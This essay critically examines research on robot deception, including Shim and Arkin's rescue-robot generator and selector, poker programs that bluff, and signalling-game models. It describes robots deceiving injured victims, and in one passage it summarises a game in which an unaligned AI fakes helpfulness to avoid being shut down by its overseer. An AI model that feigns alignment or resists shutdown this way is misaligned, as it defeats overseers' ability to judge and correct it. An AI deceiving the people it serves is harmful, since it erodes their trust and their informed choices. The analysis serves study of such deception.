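2. It removes the combinations in which the gesture and the face contradict each other, such as a sad gesture with a happy face, because these would confuse the person watching. Distance plays no part in this check, since Shim and Arkin found it hard to tie a distance to a particular emotion.
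3. It schedules the movements. Walking and gesturing can need the same joints, so the robot first moves to its new distance and then makes the gesture. The face doesn't compete for joints, so the robot holds its expression throughout.

In the rescue example, the robot stands at a personal distance from the woman with the crushed leg, and its truthful action is a fearful gesture and a negative face. The gesture can become neutral or angry, the face can become positive or neutral, and the distance can become intimate, social or public. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The filter removes the three that pair the angry gesture with the positive face, and the scheduling step removes none, which leaves 9.

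These nine combinations are a strange selection. In three of them the robot makes an angry gesture at an injured woman. In all nine it fails to keep the distance it was supposed to keep, because the algorithm combines only false parts. This excludes the most natural deception, which is staying put and looking calm. Shim and Arkin say that an action need not include every part, so a robot could omit distance. Or a designer could let any part stay truthful as long as at least one is false. The example would then give 35 deceptive combinations, or 27 after filtering.

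The description of the filter is also inconsistent. The algorithm removes only actions that pair a positive gesture with a negative face, or the reverse, but according to the accompanying explanation, it removes any action whose gesture and face belong to different emotional groups. Under that stricter rule, only three of the twelve actions would remain, all with a neutral gesture and a neutral face.

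In many cases the filter removes nothing. Holding up three fingers with a smile at a personal distance produces 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 deceptive actions, and the filter keeps all 30 because a number of fingers expresses no emotion. A happy gesture with a happy face produces 18, and the filter keeps these too, because the false gestures are sad, disgusted or neutral and the false faces are negative or neutral. If the truthful gesture and face belong to the same emotional group, the filter removes actions only when the gesture expresses anger or fear, the only two emotions in the list whose opposites are also unpleasant.

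### A false action may not mislead

The generator makes sure that an action differs from the truthful one, but it doesn't predict what anyone will conclude from that action. Pointing at the orange could mislead someone who has asked where the apple is and can't see the table. Someone who can see both fruits will know which one is the apple, and may think the robot misheard or is recommending the orange.

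Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot did make such a prediction when it chose among its false signals. Shim and Arkin left this to the part of their model that deals with opportunity, which they were still developing in 2014. Until some part of the model makes that prediction, "deceptive" mostly describes how the robot produced an action, rather than the action's effect. This is especially clear for distance, because a robot that stands two metres away instead of one is hardly conveying anything false.

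The list of opposites is another weak point. Shim and Arkin chose the general pairs because they thought people would recognise them as opposites, and they credit the emotional pairs to the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. The wheel puts anger opposite fear and joy opposite sadness, but it also puts disgust opposite trust and surprise opposite anticipation. The robot has no gesture for trust or anticipation, and Shim and Arkin paired disgust with happiness and left surprise without an opposite.

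The opposite emotion on the wheel may also be a poor one to fake. Someone who wants to hide fear from an injured woman would try to look cheerful or calm, but the list offers only anger in place of a fearful gesture.

Newer systems can generate gestures without a table of this kind. *EMOTION* (2024) describes one for humanoid robots that uses in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples supplied with the request. A researcher still checked and selected the gestures in simulation before the robot performed them, and for one version also gave up to five rounds of feedback. The aim was to make the gestures expressive, so the work doesn't show whether such a system could choose an effective false gesture.

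### Bodies and words

Leaving out speech is a problem when the robot talks. The filter compares the gesture with the face, but nothing compares either with what the robot is saying. If the robot smiles while telling the woman that her leg is badly hurt, she is unlikely to conclude that her leg is fine.

Research on animated characters suggests that she might read something else into the smile. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) had a language model choose facial expressions, gaze and head movements for a virtual speaker. They then showed people pairs of videos with the same words but different behaviour. In one pair the speaker said something positive, and 43 of 49 viewers thought her attitude was more positive when her body language was positive too. In the other pair she made a criticism, and 46 of 49 thought her attitude was more positive when she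 looked warm.

In a second study, one viewer who saw positive words paired with negative body language wrote that the speaker's face expressed "contempt and sarcasm". A contradiction can therefore convey an attitude, and a robot that combines true words with false body language may seem kind or mocking without changing what anyone believes about the facts.

Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella also found that the model needed information about the situation. Given only the line to be spoken, it chose contradictory body language in 4 of the 18 scenarios designed to call for it. When also given the preceding conversation and a description of the setting, it did so in 16. Shim and Arkin's generator works from the truthful action and a list of nearby objects, so it has no such information.

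By removing combinations that might confuse people, Shim and Arkin's filter rules out one way of dazzling them, which Bell and Whaley counted as a form of deception in its own right. It also rules out some actions that might help a person notice the deception. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose giving robots seemingly involuntary signs that they are deceiving someone, partly to limit the loss of trust. They outline a classroom game for testing the idea but report no results. A designer who adopted their proposal would want to keep some of the contradictory combinations that the filter removes.

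### Gestures without an audience

Shim and Arkin showed the gestures on a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, and left studies with people for later. The simulations show that the program can turn one gesture into another, but not that anyone would recognise the false gesture, believe it or benefit from it. The Nao also can't change its facial expression (Moshkina, 2012, *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect*), so demonstrating the rules for the face, and the filter that depends on them, would need a different robot.

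There is better evidence that people can recognise emotion in the way the Nao moves. In an earlier online survey from the same laboratory, people could identify its emotional behaviour from short video clips. Moshkina then had a Nao guide people around a mock disaster site and ask them to leave. In one condition, it walked nervously after the lights went out, then crouched and put a hand in front of its face. People in that condition rated their own nervousness at 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for those whose robot showed no emotion. The robot's displays of nervousness and fear also led people to respond to its request earlier and faster.

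So a false emotional gesture from the generator could plausibly influence someone. But Moshkina's robot also spoke higher and faster when acting nervous or afraid, so her experiment can't separate the effect of the gestures from that of the voice, which Shim and Arkin's generator doesn't control.

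## How does a case-based selector choose between truth and deception?

Shim and Arkin's 2014 generator can find thirty ways for a robot to mislead someone with a raised hand, but it doesn't determine which of them would help, or whether the truth would help more. In 2015 they described a selector that makes this choice for a rescue robot. The robot searches its casebase for victims whose condition was similar to the current victim's, picks an action that benefited one of them, and adjusts it to the present circumstances.

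The researchers chose case-based reasoning over reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Reinforcement learning needs many training experiences before it settles on a good policy, which they thought impractical for search and rescue. A case-based robot generalises only when it faces a decision, so experts can load some cases before its first rescue and let it collect more as it works. They admit it may generalise poorly at first. Trial and error would also involve telling harmful lies to injured people, an argument they don't mention.

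### What a case contains

Each case has the form [*s*, *a*, *r*]. The situation *s* lists features of the victim and the surroundings. The action *a* is either the truthful action or one of the deceptive alternatives from the generator. The benefit *r* is a whole-number rating of how much the action helped or harmed the victim.

Shim and Arkin illustrate this with a fire. The benefit ranges from −3 to +3, and the situation has six features. Three are vital signs: breathing (normal between 10 and 30 breaths a minute), pulse and heartbeat (both normal between 60 and 100 beats a minute). The others are the victim's emotion, the room temperature (normal between 14 and 32°C) and a reading from a carbon monoxide sensor. Every feature except emotion is either 1 or 0, and 1 means normal for the vital signs and temperature.

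To compare a stored situation with the present one, the robot gives each feature a score *k* between 0 and 1:

- If the feature has two possible values, *k* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
- If it is a number, *k* is 1 minus the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range.
- If it has three or more categories, *k* comes from a lookup table.
- If the casebase marks the feature "don't care", *k* is 1.

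The overall similarity is a weighted average of these scores:

similarity = (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

In the fire example, temperature has a weight of 2 because rescuers check it first, and emotion has a weight of 2 because the deception is meant to manage it. The other four features each have a weight of 1.

The lookup table for emotions contains some odd similarity scores. It scores anger and disgust as identical and gives fear a similarity of 0.5 to anger, disgust and sadness. Surprise has a similarity of 0.5 to happiness and 0 to fear, so the robot would sooner match someone startled by a falling beam with a happy victim than with a frightened one.

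### Choosing among similar cases

The robot then selects an action:

1. It ranks the cases by similarity and takes the top *n*.
2. It discards any whose action had no positive benefit.
3. If several cases remain, it picks one at random, with chances in proportion to their benefits.
4. If none remain, it takes the next *n* cases and repeats the process.
5. It adapts the action in the chosen case, using rules that the designers wrote beforehand.
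6. If it reaches the end of the casebase without finding a positive benefit, it performs the truthful action.

Truth is therefore only a weak default, because the procedure sets no minimum similarity. A robot that has never seen anyone like the present victim keeps searching until it finds an action that once helped somebody. In the fire example, four of the ten cases have positive benefits, so the robot would never reach the default for any victim.

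The random draw also weights the top *n* cases only by their benefit, not their similarity, so when *n* is large, a poor match with a high score can be more likely to be chosen than a close match with a lower one. If the draw is between a truthful action that scored +3 and a deceptive one that scored +1, the robot will deceive one time in four.

Shim and Arkin write that the robot keeps only cases with a benefit above zero, but their pseudocode also keeps cases with a benefit of exactly zero. This makes no difference if another case in the batch has a positive benefit, because a case with zero benefit has no chance of being drawn. But if every case kept has zero benefit, the pseudocode ends the search and starts a draw in which no case can be selected.

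### A frightened victim in a fire

Suppose the robot meets a victim who is breathing normally but has an abnormal pulse and heartbeat and is afraid. The temperature is normal and the gas feature is 1, so the situation is ⟨1, 0, 0, fear, 1, 1⟩. The robot has ten cases, which experts scored by predicting how each action would affect the victim.

| Case | Breathing, pulse, heartbeat | Emotion | Temperature, gas | Action | Benefit | Similarity as printed | Similarity recomputed |
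|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Anger | 1, 1 | Truth | −1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Disgust | 1, 1 | Deception A | +1 | 0.75 | **0.625** |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Fear | 1, 1 | Deception B | +2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | Happiness | 1, 1 | Truth | +3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0 | Sadness | 1, 1 | Deception A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 0 | Anger | 0, 0 | Deception B | −3 | 0.625 | **0.5** |
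| 7 | 1, 0, 0 | Disgust | 0, 0 | Truth | +1 | 0.625 | **0.5** |
| 8 | 0, 0, 0 | Fear | 0, 0 | Deception A | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0, 0, 0 | Happiness | 1, 0 | Deception B | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0, 0, 0 | Sadness | 0, 1 | Truth | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Case 3 matches the victim on breathing, emotion, temperature and gas, but not on pulse or heartbeat. It scores 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

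Three of the printed similarities don't match the lookup table. The table gives disgust and fear a similarity of 0.5, so case 2 should score 5 out of 8, or 0.625, not the printed 0.75. Cases 6 and 7 should each score 4 out of 8, or 0.5, not the printed 0.625. The printed figures would be right if disgust and anger were identical to fear, but the figure for case 1, which also has an angry victim, correctly uses 0.5 for the similarity between anger and fear.

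Shim and Arkin report that the robot selects case 3, but they don't give a value for *n*. With their printed figures, cases 2, 3 and 5 tie for first place. A robot that retrieved three cases would discard case 5, then choose case 3 two times in three and case 2 otherwise. With the corrected figures, cases 1 and 2 tie for third place. If the robot retrieves case 1 instead of case 2, it is certain to choose case 3. The errors therefore change how likely the robot is to choose each of two deceptive actions, but it would start from a deceptive action with either set of figures.

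The example's two deceptive actions have their labels reversed, according to the definitions in the 2014 generator. Deception A, labelled omission, replaces a positive gesture and face with negative ones. Deception B, labelled commission, removes the emotional display. The example also gives each action a spoken part, which the generator leaves out, with no explanation of how the robot would compose a false statement.

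The robot's truthful action matches the state of the surroundings, so in a safe room the robot makes a positive gesture, shows a positive face and describes the situation. The deception that earned +2 in case 3 therefore means withholding good news from a frightened person. It is hard to see why an expert would expect that to calm them.

The woman with the crushed leg could easily have the same readings as this victim. She may be frightened, with a racing pulse, in a part of the building where the air is mild. None of the six features records her injury, whether she has asked about it, or whether she can see it.

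### Rules that change the action

Case 3 recommends deception, but before acting, the robot lists the features that differ between the stored victim and the present one and looks for rules attached to them. In this worked example, those features are pulse and heartbeat. One rule requires the truthful action when at least two of the three vital signs are abnormal. That rule applies here, so the robot tells the truth.

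This rule is meant to protect people whose lives may be in danger. Shim and Arkin credit it partly to Jennifer Lois's study of volunteer rescuers. They also cite the study for its observation that rescuers sometimes conceal how badly a victim is hurt. The rule conflicts with that practice, since the worst-hurt victims are the most likely to have two abnormal vital signs.

The rule may also stop the robot from deceiving the people it was supposed to calm. Fear alone can push a healthy person's heart rate above 100. Pulse and heartbeat are normally the same number, so a fast heart rate will usually make both abnormal and trigger the rule.

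Yet the rule doesn't protect every victim in danger, because the robot checks it only if the vital signs in the chosen case differ from the present ones. Suppose an expert adds a case with the readings ⟨1, 0, 0, sadness, 1, 1⟩, in which deception scored +2. If the robot chose that case for the frightened victim, the vital signs would match and the robot would deceive the victim. This makes sense if the rules exist only to correct for differences between cases, but then the protection depends on which case the robot chooses.

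Another rule requires the truthful action in a very risky environment, defined as one where temperature and gas are both 0. The gas feature is described as "gas detected or not" and is 1 if the sensor's reading is "true", so taken literally, 1 means that the sensor has found carbon monoxide. The rule would then apply to a room with an abnormal temperature and no gas, but not to one with both an abnormal temperature and gas. In the second room, the robot would display a positive face about the surroundings while the frightened victim breathed carbon monoxide. The example makes more sense if 1 means that the air is clear, but someone building the robot would have to guess this.

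The remaining rule gives the robot a neutral gesture and face when one victim's emotion, stored or present, is pleasant and the other's is unpleasant. This rule can override the one about vital signs. If the robot retrieved all ten cases, it would choose case 4, the happy victim, three times in seven. Because that victim differs from the present one in both vital signs and emotion, both rules would apply. The vital-signs rule would select the truthful action, but if the program checks the features in the order listed, it checks emotion later and replaces the truthful action with the neutral one. Under the 2014 definitions, showing nothing in place of a truthful emotion is deception by omission.

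### Learning from the result

After the robot acts, an expert observes how the victim's condition has changed and scores the benefit. In the example, the truthful action earns +2. The robot stores this as an eleventh case, so an identical victim would now match it perfectly.

The robot keeps its casebase small by merging cases that have the same action and benefit. It uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from circuit design for simplifying logical expressions. If an action worked equally well in situations ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ and ⟨1, 1, 0⟩, the third feature evidently made no difference, so the two become ⟨1, 1, don't care⟩. For features with more than two values, an extended version of the algorithm merges the cases once every value has appeared.

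Shim and Arkin add a third situation, ⟨1, 0, 1⟩, but do not merge it. The algorithm can use a situation more than once, so it would also combine ⟨1, 0, 1⟩ with ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ to give ⟨1, don't care, 1⟩. In the fire example, nothing merges because no earlier case pairs the truthful action with a benefit of +2.

A more serious problem is that the robot can record a harmful lie without becoming less likely to repeat it. Suppose it tries the deception from case 3 on a victim with exactly the same readings, and the expert scores the result −3. Cases 6 and 9 pair the same action with the same benefit, but their situations differ too much from this one to merge with it, so the robot adds a new case. When it next meets such a victim, case 3 and the new case both match perfectly. The robot discards the new case because its benefit is negative, and case 3, still scored +2, can win the draw again. Shim and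 Arkin want the casebase to keep the actions that help victims most, but their updating algorithm never lowers an old score or removes a case that later results contradict.

### What the benefit score leaves out

The selector uses one casebase to judge both motive and opportunity, so the benefit score is the robot's only information about either. A score of −2 could mean that the victim believed the lie and it harmed her, perhaps by keeping her from mentioning a symptom, or that she saw through it. In the first case the robot should avoid that deception altogether, but in the second it might only need better timing.

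For deception to be in the victim's interest, it should also help her more than honesty would, but the selector checks only whether it helped. No two of the ten cases have the same situation, so the casebase has no record of how the truthful action would have worked on the victim in case 3. She might have scored +3 if the robot had told her that the room was safe. The new scores have a similar weakness, because the expert rates the change in the victim's condition after the robot acts, and painkillers or a doctor's arrival could have caused that change.

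The score also leaves out any trust lost after the expert assigns it. A victim may calm down at once, learn an hour later that the robot misled her, and then ignore its next instruction. Others who hear about the deception may do the same. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues cite a questionnaire study in which deceptive behaviour reduced people's trust in robots, although most participants found it acceptable when it benefited them.

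Cases with similar readings can also differ morally. Two frightened victims in the same room might have the same pulse, but one has told the robot that she would rather not hear about her injuries, while the other has to decide whether to let a surgeon amputate her leg and has asked for the facts. The robot gives them a similarity of 1 because it compares only what its sensors measure. Adding sensors wouldn't fix this unless someone also made a request for the truth a feature and gave it enough weight to override the others.

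A later selector by Chen, Arkin and colleagues addresses the moral question more directly. It decides whether a robot should give older adults false encouragement while they practise sorting pills. Its cases store probabilities of deceiving or telling the truth, drawn from surveys of ordinary adults and ethics experts, rather than a score for the outcome. But it uses only two yes-or-no features to describe a situation, whether the person is performing acceptably and whether she is frustrated, so it would also miss the difference between the two victims.

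In 2015 Shim and Arkin were still preparing to test their selector with people. The abstract of Shim's dissertation, *The benefits of other-oriented robot deception in human-robot interaction* (2017), mentions studies with human subjects, which her own summary describes as a search for contexts in which deception could help. Shim and Arkin's 2016 study with older adults had the same aim. Neither the abstract nor the summary mentions a trial of the selector, so the fire example remains the main illustration of how it works.

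### Deceiving someone whose interests you share

The selector and the hiding robot's test for deception give opposite answers in the case that matters most to Shim and Arkin. According to Georgia Tech, the hiding robot deceived only when it was in conflict with the seeker and would benefit from the deception. The selector requires neither condition and counts only the benefit to the mark.

The disagreement is about more than the choice of threshold. If a rescue robot's sole aim is the victim's welfare, its outcomes are the same as hers. Wagner and Arkin's formula for correspondence then gives 1, the value for identical interests, whenever their actions affect those outcomes, so no useful threshold could let the robot deceive her.

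The idea that a true message serves parties with the same interests works for two robots searching together for a lost object, but it assumes that the information itself does no harm. In an outcome matrix, a message matters only by changing what someone believes she will gain or lose. The matrix cannot represent a victim who understands the facts but panics and does something she would not have chosen when calm.

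A designer could get round this by changing what the victim's numbers stand for. Suppose she can lie still or struggle, the robot gains 10 more if she lies still, and the robot's actions don't directly affect either party's outcome. If the numbers record her welfare, lying still is also worth 10 more to her, and correspondence is 2(10 × 10) / (10² + 10²) = 1. If they record what she wants at that moment, to pull herself free, lying still is worth 10 less to her, and correspondence is −1. The robot's outcome depends entirely on her in both versions, so deception meets the test only when the numbers record what she wants.

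Much of the dispute about benevolent deception depends on this choice between wishes and welfare. If the matrix represents the patient's wishes, the test does not distinguish a robot that calms her from one that hides from a soldier, because both are trying to get the other party to do something that party doesn't want to do. Representing her welfare instead removes the conflict from the matrix, along with any sign that the robot is overriding her. The selector uses welfare and relies on an expert to judge what is good for her. It could not detect whether the expert was giving high scores to whatever made victims easier for the rescue team to manage.

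### Bluffing from stored hands

Poker programs are a better-tested example of case-based agents in a setting where deception is routine. *CASPER*, a presentation by Watson and Rubin about a poker program, lists bluffing and deception among the reasons for studying the game. Their programs look up what good players did in similar positions. Those players sometimes bet heavily on weak cards, so the programs can bluff without explicitly deciding to.

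Sartre is the more successful of their programs. Rubin and Watson (2012), in *Case-Based Strategies in Computer Poker*, describe each of its cases as a position with three features: the strength of the player's hand, the betting so far, and whether the shared cards make a straight or a flush possible. The case also records how often the expert players folded, called or raised in that position, and how much each choice won or lost on average. Sartre finds the most similar case and applies one of three policies:

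- The probabilistic policy chooses each action as often as the experts did.
- The most-frequent policy always chooses their commonest action.
- The best-outcome policy chooses the action with the best recorded result.

Suppose the experts folded a particular weak hand 70 percent of the time, called with it 10 percent and raised 20 percent. The probabilistic policy would bluff by raising one time in five, and the most-frequent policy would never bluff. The best-outcome policy would bluff every time if those raises had won the most.

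Rubin and Watson played the policies against each other for 18,000 hands per pairing. The best-outcome policy lost to both of the others, by 0.076 small bets per hand to the most-frequent policy and by 0.036 to the probabilistic one. A small bet is the fixed stake in the early rounds. Rubin and Watson suggest that the best-outcome policy lost because a good outcome doesn't necessarily mean the decision was good, since a foolish raise wins if the right card turns up.

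The same problem could affect the rescue robot, because its random draw favours the actions with the best recorded benefits. Each of its scores comes from one expert's prediction or one victim's reaction, whereas Sartre's outcomes were averaged over many hands. The robot might do better if it copied what experienced rescuers most often do instead of favouring the actions with the best results. But Rubin and Watson think the most-frequent policy did well partly because its opponents didn't try to exploit predictable play. A rescue robot that always reassured people in the same way could become predictable too.

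Sartre finished second of 19 programs on total winnings in a 2011 competition for two-player poker with fixed bets. It also won about 0.31 small bets per hand over nearly 30,000 hands against people online, though anyone could play and some may have been poor players. These results show that stored cases can support strong play in a game of hidden information, but they don't show how much of the money won came from bluffs.

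The older program, CASPER, played poorly against opponents unlike those in its stored cases. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Improving a Case-Based Texas Hold'em Poker Bot*, filled its casebase with hands played between other programs. Against such programs, the cases it retrieved were about 90 percent similar to the position it faced, and it roughly broke even against the strongest of them. Against people playing for real money, similarity fell to about 50 percent and CASPER lost 0.07 small bets per hand. The experimenters stopped after it had lost about $50.

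They then let CASPER store 10,000 new hands from games against people for play money. The average similarity in those games rose from about 50 to 70 percent, and CASPER's winnings rose from at most 0.20 small bets per hand to 0.35. But Watson and colleagues warned that it had learned to bet recklessly from people who had no money at stake, and that this might be disastrous in games for real money. A rescue robot that practised on volunteers in a staged fire could likewise learn behaviour unsuited to a real one, since volunteers know nobody will die.

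CASPER's designers could at least see the problem in the similarity figures. The program used cases that were more than 97 percent similar if it found any, and otherwise used the nearest 20, however distant. An early version of Sartre checked or called when it found no match. Rubin and Watson later dropped this default because better measures of similarity let the program generalise from its nearest case. That makes sense in poker, where a player has to act and calling is often a mistake. Shim and Arkin's robot has a more defensible default available, which is to tell the truth. If it required a minimum similarity before using a case, it would be honest with any victim who resembled none of those in its casebase.

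## Can deception work on a listener who expects it?

Most of the robots described so far deceived targets that weren't expecting it. Wagner and Arkin's seekers, for example, treated every signal they noticed as genuine. A more careful seeker would consider whether a hiding robot had left such a clear trail on purpose. Game theorists study such exchanges with the *signalling game*, in which an informed sender sends a message and a receiver acts on it.

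### The signalling game

Suppose a hider is in one of two corridors, left or right, with equal probability. He shouts the name of a corridor, and a seeker then has time to search only one. The game has five steps:

1. Chance gives the sender a *type*, a fact that he knows and the receiver doesn't. Here it is the corridor he is hiding in. The receiver knows only the odds.
2. The sender sends a message.
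3. The receiver updates her belief about the type, using Bayes's rule and what she expects each type to say.
4. She chooses an action.
5. Each player gets a payoff, which can depend on the type, the message and the action.

The players are in *equilibrium* when neither could do better by changing strategy alone and the receiver's beliefs fit what the sender does. The receiver then knows how often each type of sender lies, but not which type she has met.

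### When talk is free

If shouting carries no penalty and the seeker wins exactly what the hider loses, the shout can't help either of them. Suppose a hider who shouted "left" was more likely to be in the left corridor. The seeker would go left when she heard it, so a hider in the left corridor would start shouting "right". Crawford's lecture *Deceived while Rational* (2019) gives the general argument. An informative message would help the receiver, which in this kind of game hurts the sender, so the sender would do better to make it uninformative. Economists call the result *babbling*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that when interests are identical, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything.

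Most advice falls between these extremes. Imagine a scout robot that reports the severity of a fire on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The commander wants to send a share of her crews equal to the severity. Its designers made the robot slightly overprotective of the people in its building, so it tries to get her to send 0.1 more than that. If she took its figures at face value, it would add 0.1 to each. Once she learned to subtract 0.1, the robot would add 0.2, and no exact figure would stay believable.

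The commander can still believe a vaguer report. Suppose the robot says "minor" when the severity is below 0.3 and "serious" when it is above. The commander then sends 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a severity of 0.3, the robot would like her to send 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the smaller response when the severity is below 0.3 and the larger one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. The commander's average squared error falls from 0.083 with no report to 0.031.

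Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the rule behind these numbers: neighbouring ranges must differ in length by four times the gap between the two parties' wishes. A gap of 0.1 allows only two ranges, and a gap of 0.05 allows three. With a gap of 0.25 or more, the commander should ignore the robot. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only the range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

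### When talk is expensive

Michael Spence's model of the job market shows how the effort needed to send a message can deter deception. Employers would pay able workers more but can't tell who they are. If a degree takes less effort for able workers than for others, only able workers may find it worth getting. Employers can then treat the degree as a sign of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful.

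Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, describe a game in which the penalty for deception is too small to deter it. An AI system is either aligned with its human overseer or not, with equal probability. It chooses whether to help people, and the overseer then chooses whether to shut it down. She gains 1 for leaving an aligned system on or shutting an unaligned one down, and loses 1 for either mistake. The unaligned system loses 1 if it helps and gains 1 if it doesn't. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if she shuts it down. Pretending to be helpful therefore lowers its payoff by 2, while avoiding shutdown raises it by 20.

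In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues examine, aligned and unaligned systems both help, and the overseer leaves both on. If staying on were worth less than a tenth as much to the unaligned system, it would stop pretending, and the overseer could take helpfulness as proof of alignment. When every system helps, she learns nothing from watching, and if the two types are equally likely, she expects the same payoff from leaving a system on as from shutting it down. If slightly more than half of the systems were unaligned and all of them helped, she would do better to shut them all down.

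Messages range from *cheap talk*, which carries no penalty and which nobody can check, to those that a sender can withhold but can't falsify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where a sender can lie but incurs a penalty for it.

### A bluff against someone who knows the odds

When messages carry stakes, deception can succeed against someone who knows exactly how often to expect it. Suppose there is $1 in the pot, and a player is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. He can bet $1 or decline to bet, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If he bets, his opponent can call or fold.

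In equilibrium he bets with every winning hand and half of his losing ones, so a third of his bets are bluffs. If his opponent calls, she wins $2 a third of the time and loses $1 otherwise, so she breaks even on average. She folds half the time, so a bluff also breaks even, winning $1 as often as it loses $1.

The bettor averages 75 cents a hand. If he never bluffed and she always folded to his bets, he would average 50 cents. Knowing his strategy doesn't help her. If she called every bet, he would stop bluffing and collect an extra dollar with each winning hand, for an average of $1 a hand. If she folded to every bet, he would bet on every hand and average the same amount.

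### Two corridors and a few believers

The hider gives up nothing by shouting, so his shout has no such power over a seeker who knows his strategy. But some seekers may believe him. Suppose a share *q* of seekers search whichever corridor he names, and the rest know how often he lies.

If he always lies, the believers go to the wrong corridor and the others go to the right one, so he escapes with probability *q*. If he names a corridor at random, the believers find him half the time. The others learn nothing from the message and have to guess, so they also find him half the time. Always lying therefore gives him a better chance of escape than naming a corridor at random only if *q* is above one half.

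| Share of believers | Escapes if he always lies | Escapes if he lies three times in four | Escapes if he names a corridor at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.7 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| *q* = 0.4 | 40% | 45% | 50% |

The middle column shows that telling the truth occasionally doesn't help. When *q* is 0.7, it loses more escapes from believers than it gains by confusing the others, and when *q* is 0.4, it still does worse than choosing at random.

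The share of seekers who must believe the hider for always lying to beat sending random messages depends on the number of hiding places. With three corridors, as in Wagner and Arkin's experiments, a seeker who knows that the hider is lying can rule out the named corridor but still has to guess between the other two. Always lying is then better if more than a third of seekers believe the hider. With *n* corridors, the threshold is 1/*n*.

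### Believers and second-guessers

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) develops a fuller model of this kind, starting from D-Day. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, then landed in Normandy. It is puzzling that the Germans trusted a message an enemy could so easily fake, and that the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, which was the more valuable target in Crawford's simplified version.

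In his model, some senders always tell the truth and others always lie, while some receivers always believe a message and others always assume the opposite. The remaining players are *sophisticated*, meaning that they know how common each of these rules is and respond as well as they can. If most players are sophisticated, the outcome is the same as if nobody could send messages. If few are, sophisticated senders choose the message that fools the most common kind of receiver and then go for the lesser prize, as the Allies did. Crawford found no sensible equilibrium in which they go for the greater one.

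A truthful message can be the best deception if most receivers expect a lie. If 60 percent of seekers always assume the hider is lying, 30 percent believe him and 10 percent know his strategy, he escapes 60 percent of the time by telling the truth and 30 percent by lying. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and walks into the ambush.

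There is experimental evidence that people believe more than they should. Crawford describes a study by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver wanted to match the true number. Depending on the condition, the sender wanted her to choose the true number or a number one or two higher. When the sender wanted a number two higher, receivers should have ignored the messages and chosen 3 every time. But senders who exaggerated still gave away some of the truth, and receivers believed them too readily. The senders were human, so a designer can learn little from the study about how many people would believe a robot.

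### Knowing the average but not the moment

Receivers can also draw wrong conclusions from accurate information. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, consider the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose that half of people are honest and always look others in the eye, while the other half are manipulators who do so only when they have something to gain, which is 20 percent of the time.

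A listener who knows only this average will estimate that someone who looks her in the eye is honest with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.83. But in the encounters where manipulators have something to gain, everybody makes eye contact, so the correct probability is 0.5. If she trusts anyone she thinks is at least 70 percent likely to be honest, she will trust every manipulator who tries this. The trick stops working once manipulators have something to gain in more than about 43 percent of encounters, because her estimate then falls below 70 percent.

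Ettinger and Jehiel link this mistake to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. They also show that it can lose a player points in a game of pure conflict. In their two-round example, the first player can expect about 7.8 points against a fully rational opponent but can get 12 against a coarse reasoner. He spends the first round imitating a predictable type of player, which earns him 5 points when he could have had 5.5. His opponent then believes he is the predictable type with probability two-thirds, when the correct probability is one half. She acts on that belief in the second round, and her mistake lets him earn 7 points.

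*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) tested a similar idea with people. Each receiver played twenty periods, one of which counted for more than the rest, and learned after each period whether the sender had lied. Some senders were people who gained when the receiver made a mistake, and the others were machines that always told the truth.

In Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), human senders told the truth until the important period and then lied about 25 percent of the time. This strategy earned more than the others they used. Most receivers who hadn't yet caught a lie took no special care in the important period. The results fit a model in which three-quarters of people reason coarsely. A robot that has always told the truth could exploit the same lack of care, so its record is weak evidence of what it will do when the stakes rise.

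### A corridor the seeker doesn't know about

All of these models assume that the players agree on which moves are possible. A *hypergame* drops this assumption and gives each player a separate picture of the game. Davis (2016) gives an example in *Deception in Game Theory*, a survey and thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. Two people are choosing a film. One believes there are only two films to choose from and works out the best way to decide between them. The other knows about a third, which she prefers to both, and goes to see it.

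If the building has a third corridor that isn't on the seeker's map, the hider can use it and escape every time. It makes no difference what he shouts or how well she understands his habits, because she only considers two corridors. The induced matrix in Wagner and Arkin's algorithm has a similar effect, since the mark reasons correctly from false payoffs.

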